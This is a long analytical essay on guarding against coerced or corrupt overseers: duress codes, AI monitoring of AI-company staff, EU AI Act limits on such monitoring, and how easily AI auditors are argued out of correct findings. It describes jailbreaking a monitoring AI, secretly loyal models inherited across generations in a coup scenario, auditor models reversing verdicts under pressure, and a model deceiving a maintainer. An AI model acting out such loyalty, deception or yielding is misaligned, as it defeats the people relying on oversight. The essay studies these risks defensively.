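The table uses the odds formula to compare these sources, on the assumption that attackers force one sign-off in 10,000. The figures for the duress code are invented for illustration: half of all victims use the code, and an overseer enters it by mistake once in 100,000 sign-offs.

| Evidence | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
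|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detection from text | 74.4% | 25.6% | 0.03% |
| Polygraph, looser setting | 80% | 16% | 0.05% |
| Skin conductance in the laboratory | 96.8% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Duress code (assumed figures) | 50% | 0.001% | 83% |

Although the duress code misses half the victims, it is still by far the most informative method because honest overseers almost never set it off. The polygraph and text figures are also high estimates, because they measure lie detection and the methods may not detect coercion equally well.

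Combining weak signals could help. If two signals are independent, the observer can multiply their effects on the odds of coercion, so a skin reading that raises the odds by a factor of 44 and an unusual decision that raises them by a factor of 10 would together raise them by a factor of 440. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods but found no serious studies of doing so. In an office, though, the signals would often share an innocent cause. A hard deadline may make a reviewer tense, bring her impatient messages and lead her to approve a file unusually fast. An observer that treated these three signals as independent would greatly overestimate the chance that someone had threatened her.

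### What an alarm should trigger

Ditz and colleagues recommend escalation procedures but do not specify what the recipient of an alarm should do next. A careless response could get someone hurt. If the company suspends the reviewer's account or sends a guard to her desk, the attacker may learn that she has signalled, or wrongly believe that she has.

The obvious precaution is to hold the approval quietly and to hold some innocent approvals at random as cover. Random holds give surprisingly little protection. Suppose the attacker thinks it equally likely that the reviewer will signal or obey. The company holds every approval that comes with a signal, and a random share r of the rest. Once he sees a hold, the chance that she signalled is

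0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5r) = 1/(1 + r)

If the company holds 10% of ordinary approvals, the attacker can be 91% sure that she signalled. If it holds half, he can be 67% sure. He learns nothing only if the company holds every approval. An AI company with a few releases a year could impose a standard delay of several days on all of them, but a hospital could not do the same with urgent scans.

During the delay, a second reviewer could examine the file without hearing about the alarm. If the model is unsafe, this person can reject it on its merits without implicating the victim. Routine second reviews would also make threats less useful. Suppose an attacker controls five people in a pool of 20 reviewers, including the first reviewer. If the company chooses the second reviewer at random from the other 19, the attacker has a 4 in 19 chance of controlling that person too.

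Meanwhile, someone from outside the victim's reporting line who is trained to deal with threats should contact her through a channel the attacker is unlikely to be watching. The company should decide, based on her safety, when to involve the police, when to confront the suspect, and how long to keep acting as if nothing has happened.

The response should match the strength of the evidence. A duress code justifies treating the threat as real from the start, while weaker evidence, such as a sensor reading or a flagged message, justifies a discreet question and a second look at the decision. The National Research Council similarly advised that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should lead to further investigation, never directly to action against the employee.

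The company should tell people that these safeguards exist but keep the codes secret. Gupta and Gao warn that their lock could endanger a user if the attacker had never heard of it, because he might mistake her failure to produce the key for defiance. Overseers also need to know that a false alarm will not count against them. A reviewer who was once reprimanded for mistyping her code may hesitate to use it when someone is coercing her.

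## AI monitoring of staff at AI companies

A coerced reviewer can release one dangerous model, but other people at an AI company could do more harm. An engineer could copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and give them to a foreign government. A manager could secretly weaken a safeguard, and a chief executive could use the company's best systems to seize power over a country. AI could review nearly everything these people do, whereas human security staff can review only a small part of it.

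### The case for reviewing every sensitive action

Buck Shlegeris argued in Redwood Research's June 2024 essay on computer security that companies know of many rules that would make them safer, but don't adopt them because the rules take too much labour or depend on trusting whoever enforces them. AI reduces this labour enough to make screening every command practical.

Suppose that 2,000 employees each type 300 commands a day, or 600,000 in all. A person who spends 30 seconds on each command can review 960 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 625 full-time reviewers. If an AI reads all the commands instead and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises about 60 false alarms a day, which two people can check at 15 minutes each.

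Shlegeris also suggested having AI investigate every odd event on the network and write the long, tedious lists of permissions that limit each program to the access it needs. More radically, a company could take dangerous access away from its staff. A system administrator would describe a task in plain English and an AI would carry it out, which would make it harder to hide an attack in a cleverly written command. But the company would then have to trust the AI with the access it took from the administrator.

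Although the essay assumes a loyal AI, it does consider an insider who tricks the AI with a jailbreak, a message that gets a model to ignore its rules. Its main answer is that a spy can't afford many failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the company catches each failed attempt with probability q, the chance that the spy succeeds before getting caught is

s / [s + (1 − s)q]

With s at 1% and q at 50%, the spy's chance of success is about 2%, whereas a spy with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. A limitation noted in the essay is that spies can practise at home on public models. If practice raises s to 50%, their chance rises to 67%. The company can make practice less useful by hiding the suspect's writing from the AI when other evidence, such as a list of network connections, is enough to judge the case.

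Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these measures would radically reduce security risk overall. He was more confident that they could make it much harder for insiders to steal large amounts of data.

### Objections to the essay

The most detailed objection in the comments was that the observer would become the best target for an attack. Spies already prize system administrators for their access, and an AI that reads everything and can block anyone would be even more useful to them. An insider who fooled it could have it delete logs and invent evidence. If an honest employee noticed, the AI could fake a convincing email showing that employee leaking secrets. The commenter added that a company can test whether a new model is more capable than the last, but a security system may look safe only because its builders have missed a weakness in it.

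Much of this danger comes from the observer's powers. An AI that can only read records and report does less damage when someone fools it. An employee it accuses should also be able to check the original records. The essay's answers to jailbreaks do not cover invented evidence.

Another commenter doubted that a model could be both clever enough to monitor staff and safe enough to trust. Someone replied that GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for spotting suspicious actions in 2024. Current models are far better at this, but the worry about trust remains because Claude Mythos 5 was capable enough to deceive a software maintainer in July 2026.

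Monitoring also raised practical doubts. Many organisations don't record which internet addresses their computers look up, because there are too many lookups. An employee who knows the company monitors one command line can enter the same commands in another program. Staff at a fast-moving AI company may threaten to join a competitor if security slows them down.

In *Control & Computer Security* (Kelly, 2025), a public conversation with Shlegeris, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly said that most minor security violations come from people trying to get their work done. Shlegeris pointed out that these violations make malicious activity harder to recognise. For example, if engineers routinely borrow each other's access, a thief who does the same looks normal.

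### What the companies have disclosed

In 2024 Shlegeris wrote that AI companies were not planning to use AI to monitor their staff. In 2025 Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" in its safety policy, but the security standard it was then applying did not cover more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic set a much more ambitious goal in the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which was to move toward an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. It aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". This seems to be the closest any AI company has publicly come to planning an observer AI, though it's aimed more at theft, sabotage and tampering than at poor judgement. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, so they know about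 the monitoring, unlike the police in Seattle. The public version doesn't say who would receive an alert about a senior executive.

OpenAI reportedly uses AI to search its staff's messages for the source of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report in The Information, the company's security team gives news articles about its internal affairs to a custom ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages, emails and documents. The program finds where the leaked information appeared and who had access to it. The report rests on one unnamed source, and it's unclear whether the method has caught anyone.

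Anthropic and OpenAI are also hiring people to monitor staff. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅, 2026) reports that Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found Anthropic recruiting for 33 insider-threat roles in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from 9. OpenAI wants its senior investigators to know how to use software that looks for sudden changes in a person's behaviour. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join, so the company recognises the risk of coercion as well as theft.

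A recent case shows what such monitoring might catch. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced charges against an OpenAI employee. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that he was an engineer and the device was in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A monitor that compared his searches with his duties would have had good reason to flag them. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, AI helped to catch him.

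That was an easy case in one respect, because the company's leaders were the alleged victims and wanted the culprit caught.

### When the suspect runs the company

According to Forethought, the people most likely to use AI to stage a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom would refuse to help or reveal the plan. AI systems that can do the work of these people would remove that check.

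In Forethought's main scenario for a company, a chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that obey only the chief executive. These systems make the next generation secretly loyal, so it appears to serve its users while working for the chief executive. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and eventually the armed forces buy systems that have it. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that it could be enough for 10% of systems to be loyal if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

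All this requires AI much stronger than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. Such systems now look closer. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027.

An ordinary observer AI would be weak against such a leader. The chief executive could tell staff to switch it off, or have its instructions describe the chief executive's requests as routine. Alerts might go to a security chief who owes their job to the chief executive. Even chief executives who aren't plotting anything may go unmonitored. Forethought expects some to demand unmonitored access on the grounds that monitoring slows them down or creates legal liability. Huxiu reports that security teams have no veto over executives, and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk that an outsider has compromised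 an executive.

Forethought's safeguards are meant to prevent any one person from acting alone. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, several people would review all the code, and access to a model without safety restrictions could require more than one person's permission. Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks they would still help, because some people will try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arises, and because other powerful people may resist if a leader starts removing them.

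The second reason applies only if those people notice. A commenter on the Redwood essay, writing about treaties between hostile parties, suggested an auditor that sends one of two signals every hour, "all normal" or "something is wrong", with silence counting as an alarm. An AI company could send the same signal to an outside body without revealing trade secrets, and a chief executive who switched off the observer would set off the alarm within the hour. A leader could still plot on computers that the observer doesn't monitor, so the outside body would need to check which computers the observer covers.

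### A secretly loyal observer

A corrupt leader would do better to leave the observer running and make it secretly loyal. The observer would then only have to ignore what the leader does, whereas most secretly loyal systems in Forethought's scenarios have to do something difficult, such as sabotage a model or seize a building.

Ordinary testing could easily miss an observer's favouritism towards the company's leaders. Suppose an auditor stages 100 fake thefts from the accounts of 100 employees, chosen at random from 2,000. The observer might catch every one, but the sample has only a 5% chance of including the chief executive's account. The auditor should therefore always test the leaders' accounts, preferably without telling the leaders when. Removing names from the records before the observer reads them would also make favouritism harder, although an executive's unusual duties could still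 identify them.

An auditor can also look directly for a hidden loyalty in the model. Forethought wants auditors, ideally from outside the company, to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced both. But a company whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's might be able to hide a loyalty from outsiders' tools. If several companies have models of similar ability, those models could monitor each other. A competitor's model would be unlikely to be loyal to the monitored company's chief executive, but the company would have to give that model access to its secrets.

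Other checks can show that nobody has swapped or altered the observer since its approval. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and storing copies in several safe places. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Neither method helps if the model already had the loyalty when the fingerprint was taken.

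Anthropic also tried using an oversight process to check a sample of its training data against the published principles for its models. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, which may be a sensible use of staff time. The result would be more reassuring if the company also published how often the process caught deliberately planted violations.

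### Who should receive the alerts

Kelly advises organisations to keep the team that looks for insider threats somewhat independent of the security department, much as a company separates its audit committee from its managers. This makes it harder for a corrupt security chief to suppress an alert, but it doesn't protect against a corrupt chief executive if both teams report to that person.

A board of directors is the natural recipient for alerts about a chief executive because it can dismiss one. But directors depend on managers for much of their information, and some may owe their seats to the person under suspicion. They may also fail to act. AsiaOne reports that five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it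 invests heavily in security. The complaints were about lax controls, though, and a board might respond faster to evidence of a crime.

A regulator doesn't depend on the company and may be able to force it to act. It would need staff who can understand the alerts, and a clear rule about what the company has to report. In a policy document, Anthropic defines critical safety incidents to include the theft of a model's weights and their "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification". A chief executive who had a secret loyalty built into a model could argue that the change was authorised. The rule would be stronger if no single person could authorise such a change.

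Forethought's list of suspects also includes heads of state, and a regulator may report to one. A government that received alerts about AI company staff could use the alerts against critics or to gain control of the company, much as a ruling party can use the Chinese systems against its rivals.

Sending alerts to several parties at once reduces dependence on any one of them. Forethought's list of recipients for other sensitive information about AI projects includes many of the company's employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties and independent expert bodies. If a suspect has an independent 20% chance of controlling each of three recipients, the chance of controlling all three is 0.8%. That chance would be higher if the same chief executive had helped to choose all three.

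Adding recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each has a 5% chance of revealing a confidential alert, the chance that at least one of three will reveal it is about 14%, and the person named in the alert may be innocent. One solution is to require more agreement for harmful steps than for cautious ones. Any one recipient could order the company to preserve its records and delay a release, but two would have to agree before naming or suspending a suspect.

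Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside evaluators usually get, and plans to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. These evaluators could be good recipients for an AI monitor's reports about staff because they would understand the work. Their independence would depend heavily on who pays them and who can remove them, since a company being audited can influence its auditors.

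### Sting tests on employees

A company could test whether an employee would sell secrets by having someone pose as a spy and make an offer, though rules against entrapment might apply. Researchers routinely run tests of this kind on AI models, and Shlegeris developed his essay by asking how methods for controlling AI might apply to people. He told Kelly that he hadn't thought of the entrapment rules.

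Entrapment means inducing someone to commit an offence they weren't otherwise inclined to commit. Kelly said investigators need enough grounds for suspicion before they run a sting, and that choosing an employee at random would be highly unusual. "The AI model you're red teaming doesn't have constitutional rights," he said, but the employee does. The US Constitution mainly restrains the government, so a private company would have somewhat more freedom than the FBI. The company would still have to obey employment and privacy law, and its staff might never trust it again after a sting.

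Random stings would probably work badly. Recruiting a real source takes skill and a long time, and people who sell secrets often try hard to hide their identities, so they are unlikely to accept an offer from a stranger. Suppose a company tests 2,000 people, one of whom is a spy. If the sting has a 20% chance of catching the spy and tempts 1% of the others, it will lead about 20 people who were not spies into wrongdoing and will probably still miss the spy.

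Some tests of staff are widely accepted. Companies send their employees fake phishing emails, and the usual consequence of falling for one is a short training course. Kelly said he had once fallen for one and had never heard of anyone losing a job over it. US airport security tests its screeners by sending prohibited items through the checkpoint. These tests measure whether people notice a danger, as a planted test case does for a release reviewer, without tempting them to betray anyone.

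A company can also test its AI monitoring without using deception to test its staff's loyalty. Forethought recommends that a designated team try to gain unauthorised access to models and insert secret loyalties into them under realistic conditions. The company learns whether its monitoring would catch a real attempt, and nobody is entrapped because the team members know they are taking part in a test.

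### The effect on whistleblowers

An employee collecting evidence of wrongdoing can look much like one stealing company data. Both may open files outside their normal duties, copy them and contact people outside the company. If the AI monitor flags this behaviour to management, the alert may first reach the person the whistleblower was about to report.

The reported OpenAI tool is more worrying in this respect than a system that looks for stolen weights, because its purpose is to find people who talk to the press. If one of 40 employees with access to a document leaks it, a list of those with access puts 39 innocent people under suspicion. Even an employee who had never leaked anything might avoid writing down a safety concern if an AI could later connect it to a news story. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has dismissed three researchers after a leak investigation, though nothing links their dismissal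 to this tool. The public learned about security warnings from OpenAI staff because people familiar with the warnings spoke to Reuters.

Companies have a legitimate reason to look for leaks, which can expose trade secrets or help an attacker. But an AI observer that frightens staff into silence would remove one of the few checks on a corrupt leader. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation in case other safeguards fail. Those channels would have to run on systems that the observer cannot read.

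The company could also restrict how people use the observer. It could require someone outside management to approve any search of employees' messages for a journalist's source, and have the observer send a record of every search to the same outside recipients who get its alerts. Those recipients would then see if an executive had started using it to look for critics.

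## European law on monitoring the people who oversee AI

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which gives organisations a reason to check whether their overseers do the job well. But a company that used AI for these checks would face restrictions, because the Act also treats AI that evaluates workers as high-risk and bans most AI that infers their emotions.

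### What the Act requires of overseers

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market, to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a bank or hospital that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

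*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions coercion or bribery. The "authority" that overseers must have under Article 26 most naturally means powers that the employer grants, though one could argue that an overseer under threat lacks it.

Article 14 covers high-risk systems in use, so it does not govern an AI company's decision to release a general-purpose model, and the release reviewer in earlier examples has no role under it. But an AI system that monitored her work would probably be high-risk.

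### The legal loop

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people in work-related relationships (point 4(b)). An observer AI that looks for biased or coerced employees fits this description well. The Commission reads the employment category broadly, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

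A hospital that used such an observer to check its radiologists would therefore need a person to oversee the observer. That person could also be biased or corrupt. If the hospital bought a second observer to monitor them, it would need someone to oversee that one too.

The law requires a person to oversee each high-risk AI system, but it does not require an AI system to monitor each overseer. The hospital can therefore stop adding monitors at any person it is willing to trust, whatever the regress objection implies about that trust. It could also let the first observer monitor its own overseer, as long as alerts about that person went to someone else.

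Article 14 requires that the person overseeing the observer be able to disregard its alerts and switch it off. These controls can protect a radiologist from a false alarm, but a corrupt overseer could also use them to protect an accomplice. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. In most settings, the deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have separately verified it. A hospital could similarly require two people to agree before anyone dismisses an observer's alert.

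### When an observer might be exempt

Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, including AI that detects decision-making patterns, or departures from them, after a person has completed an assessment. To qualify, the system must not be meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of checking a teacher's past grades for anomalies, which sounds much like what an observer AI would do to detect bias.

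Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that examines public administrators' completed eligibility decisions could qualify for the exemption if it reports unusual decisions for quality control, without proposing outcomes in live cases or evaluating staff. The system should explain each discrepancy, and a person should then reconsider the decision along with the original evidence.

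But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability, behaviour or performance at work. In the Commission's contrasting example, a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

An observer that reports a named reviewer as possibly biased or coerced would very likely be profiling. One that reports only that a decision differs from similar decisions is more likely to qualify for the exemption. The hospital couldn't avoid the rules by having one program flag decisions and another count each employee's flags, because the Commission would assess the two as one system.

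The boundary is still unclear. A teacher's grading pattern is the behaviour of an identifiable person at work, yet the preamble treats a check on it as low-risk. The Commission's final guidelines may resolve this. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

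*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that people can rely too heavily on an exempt system, even though Article 14's warning about automation bias no longer applies to it. A manager might accept every flag against a member of staff without much thought. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, and no authority has to approve that decision in advance.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

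Article 5 bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover physical states such as pain or fatigue.

This distinction can be hard to apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) asks whether software may detect fatigue that is a symptom of depression. Stress sensors raise a similar problem. A rise in skin conductance is physical, but it suggests coercion only if somebody interprets it as fear. A company could have the software report the reading and leave the interpretation to a manager. But if it had installed the sensor to find frightened employees, it would struggle to argue that the system wasn't meant to infer emotions.

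The company might instead rely on the safety exception, since a coerced overseer could approve something dangerous. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit safety to protecting life and health, not property against theft or fraud, and they do not allow general monitoring of stress at work. Monitoring an operator who oversees AI in a chemical plant might fall within the exception, but monitoring a loan officer almost certainly would not. The legal loop would still recur in the chemical plant, because Annex III makes emotion recognition high-risk wherever the law permits it, as the extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* shows.

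An AI lie detector is harder to classify because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, while the ban mentions only emotions. The ban doesn't cover searching the text of messages for threats, which uses no biometric data, but the rules on monitoring workers would still apply. A duress code doesn't infer emotions, because the overseer chooses to send it. The ban therefore limits employers less than it might seem to, since stress sensors would produce mostly false alarms anyway and duress codes remain available.

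### Data protection and platform work

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. An employer needs a legal basis for monitoring, must normally tell employees about it, and may collect only the data needed for its purpose. Consent is rarely a good basis, because an employee may be afraid to refuse. Searching every message an overseer sends would be hard to justify if a record of their decisions would be enough.

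Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that an organisation can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If a hospital suspended a radiologist mainly because of an AI observer's score, the suspension might still count as an automated decision even if a manager signed it.

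The same reasoning could discourage employers from auditing their overseers. Suppose a bank's loan officer accepts almost every recommendation from an AI system. An observer that measured this would produce evidence that the bank's lending decisions are in effect automated.

Auditing the loan officer for ethnic discrimination is also difficult because the auditor needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets deployers process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The rule is mainly about bias in AI systems, although its preamble recognises that deployers' actions can also lead to harmful bias. It is uncertain whether the rule covers an overseer's own prejudice. The rule also forbids giving other parties access to the data, so an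 independent alert recipient might have to rely on the deployer's summary.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets stricter limits on monitoring people who find work through apps, such as couriers. Platforms may not use automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Few of the overseers discussed so far get their work through platforms, but a content moderator might.

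The directive also protects the people who oversee a platform's automated systems from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection, even though employers are well placed to pressure overseers. Zahra Yusifli, who has studied the Act's rules on workplace AI, argues more generally that its product-safety approach does not address the unequal power of employers and workers. She calls for separate rules on AI in management.

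### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the law.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
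| Ban on inferring emotions at work | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including worker monitoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Under these dates, Article 14 will apply to a hospital's AI system for monitoring radiologists eight months before it applies to the diagnostic AI that the radiologists oversee. A private company that puts a monitoring system into service before December 2027 will not have to meet the high-risk rules unless it later changes the design significantly. The GDPR and the ban on inferring emotions would still apply.

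The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must now support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus did not change Article 26's requirement that overseers be competent.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, has separately proposed an approach to oversight that he calls institutionalised distrust. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust partly by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux would likewise design oversight on the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or have bad incentives.

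He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision while it is being made, from second-degree overseers, who check decisions afterwards and can only correct them. A doctor who considers an AI system's suggestion before choosing a treatment is a first-degree overseer. Meta's Oversight Board acted as a second-degree overseer in 2022 when it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that the company's partly automated system had removed from Facebook. An observer AI would mainly help second-degree overseers, unless it could also pause a decision before it took effect.

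Laux proposes six principles for human oversight of AI. Under the principle of justification, an organisation should show, ideally through tests, that its overseers can do the job. Periodic mandates would rotate auditors so that they don't depend on one client for repeat business, although they would also lose experience when they rotate. Collective decisions would spread power over several people, and limits on each institution's powers would let auditing bodies of similar skill check one another. Accountability would allow people to appeal or sue when oversight fails. Transparency would include telling the public when overseers rely on AI.

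The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches is better suited to preventing misconduct than to improving judgement. It can deter corruption because a briber may have to pay both reviewers. But if each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the two will agree on the right answer 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time, with nobody to break the tie. With three such reviewers, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

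Laux developed these principles mainly for public institutions, and they rest more on democratic theory than on trials of AI oversight. He expects them to improve incentives more reliably than competence. They also have a legal advantage over an observer AI. A company can rotate its reviewers or require joint decisions without having AI evaluate anyone, which avoids the loop.

### Who is responsible for an overseer's bias

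Suppose a radiologist approves a wrong AI reading. The software had prominently displayed its answer before she looked at the scan, and the hospital had given her twice the usual workload. The display, which the provider controlled, and the workload, which the hospital controlled, probably both contributed to her mistake.

The EU AI Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of the causes. Laux and Ruschemeier find it plausible that Article 26 also obliges deployers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, insofar as the deployers control its causes. This seems sensible, but the duty isn't explicit in Article 26, and the provider and deployer could each blame the other. It is also unclear whether a deployer must take steps that reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, such as cutting a radiologist's workload.

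Proving that automation bias occurred is also difficult. One bad approval could be an ordinary mistake, and re-creating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and check the times of the overseer's decisions for signs of inattention.

People will also sometimes disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider treats the result as unfair if women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may be trusting the software too much, or may have reasonably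 concluded that such a small difference means little.

Providers could respond by encouraging overseers to override their systems more often. That would make automation bias less likely, but if overseers reversed correct decisions, the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences.

### Testing whether oversight works

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test whether an organisation complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, asking whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is cheap, but an overseer could pass every item and still miss most errors. The auditor could instead have overseers work with the AI system for a set period and measure whether they notice and correct its errors.

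The second method tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes more time and expertise. To show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of errors, an auditor would need to see them catch 59 planted errors in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). At 20 minutes each, that is about 20 hours per overseer, not counting the correct cases the auditor must mix in. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

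Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing overseers only if the results are unclear. An organisation with excellent paperwork but poor oversight would then never face a test. Testing some organisations at random would reduce that risk. European and international bodies are still writing the relevant standards, and Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement could count as compliant unless those standards are concrete.

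An observer AI could make testing cheaper by planting errors during normal work and recording the results. If it scored each overseer by name, it would be a high-risk system. A hospital might avoid this by giving ten radiologists six planted errors each and recording only the total number missed, which would measure the department about as precisely as 59 planted errors would measure one person. But a radiologist who missed half would add only three misses to a total out of 60, and the hospital would not know whom to retrain.

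## How reliable AI auditors are when someone tries to sway them

A hospital that uses an observer AI to check its radiologists needs to know how often the observer is wrong, and whether a radiologist could talk it out of a correct finding. Hardly anyone has tested this on AI systems that audit people. Researchers have much more evidence on AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers or decide whether a text breaks a rule. Their tasks differ from auditing an overseer, but an observer AI would probably run on the same models.

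### When the auditor hears an explanation

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan tested whether an AI system can make an AI auditor less independent by explaining its point of view to it. The 150 test cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In each case, a model called the actor made a decision that had some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy. A second model, the auditor, gave a private verdict. In most versions of the test, the actor then replied and the auditor gave a final verdict.

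Krishnan counted a failure when the auditor first objected to a decision but later called it compliant, with or without caveats, even though the actor had supplied no new admissible evidence. When the actor could not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When the actor replied, the failure rate was about 12%. It fell to 4% when Krishnan reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence.

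In one example, the actor wanted to release a model that had passed the overall threshold but did worse on support for small businesses. Under the policy, such a weakness mattered unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved fix. The auditor noticed the gap immediately. The actor conceded the point but argued for releasing the model with an explicit disclosure and testing it further afterwards. In one in eight cases, the auditor changed its verdict to compliant. Krishnan calls this "caveat laundering", because a missing requirement becomes a caveat, which then serves as permission.

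This example is less clear-cut than it looks because the policy accepted disclosure. An auditor that approves a release on condition of disclosure has arguably applied the policy, provided somebody makes sure the disclosure happens.

The experiment was also small. As with planted test cases, finding no failures in 25 cases without a reply does not rule out a true failure rate of 8% in that condition. Krishnan does not name the models or report how many cases the 12% and 4% are based on. The failures that remained after the reminder were all about disclosing a model's weaknesses, and they were most common when the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning. This makes sense because the actor could then address the exact question the auditor had left open.

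Forbidding replies would be unfair to human overseers. A release reviewer who approved a model in ten minutes may have had a good reason, and she needs a chance to give it. Krishnan suggests a narrower rule. If the auditor objected that the actor had not met a requirement, it should approve only when the actor supplies evidence that meets it, or when the auditor explicitly drops the requirement and explains why. He doubts the rule because people often settle a question legitimately by looking at the same facts differently. It seems more workable for an observer AI, which doesn't have to clear anyone and can send the alert recipient both the original flag and the overseer's reply.

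It may also help to bring in a fresh model at that point. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models often defer to an objection that arrives as the next turn of a conversation, but are less inclined to when they evaluate both positions side by side. A second copy of the observer that took no part in the exchange could compare the flag with the reply.

### Sustained pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a much larger experiment from Meta, tested nine models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Opus from Anthropic, two versions of Grok-4.1 from xAI, and Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro from Google. After each verdict, the researchers pushed back for up to ten turns. Some challenges followed a script, while others came from an AI model that adapted its arguments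 to the conversation.

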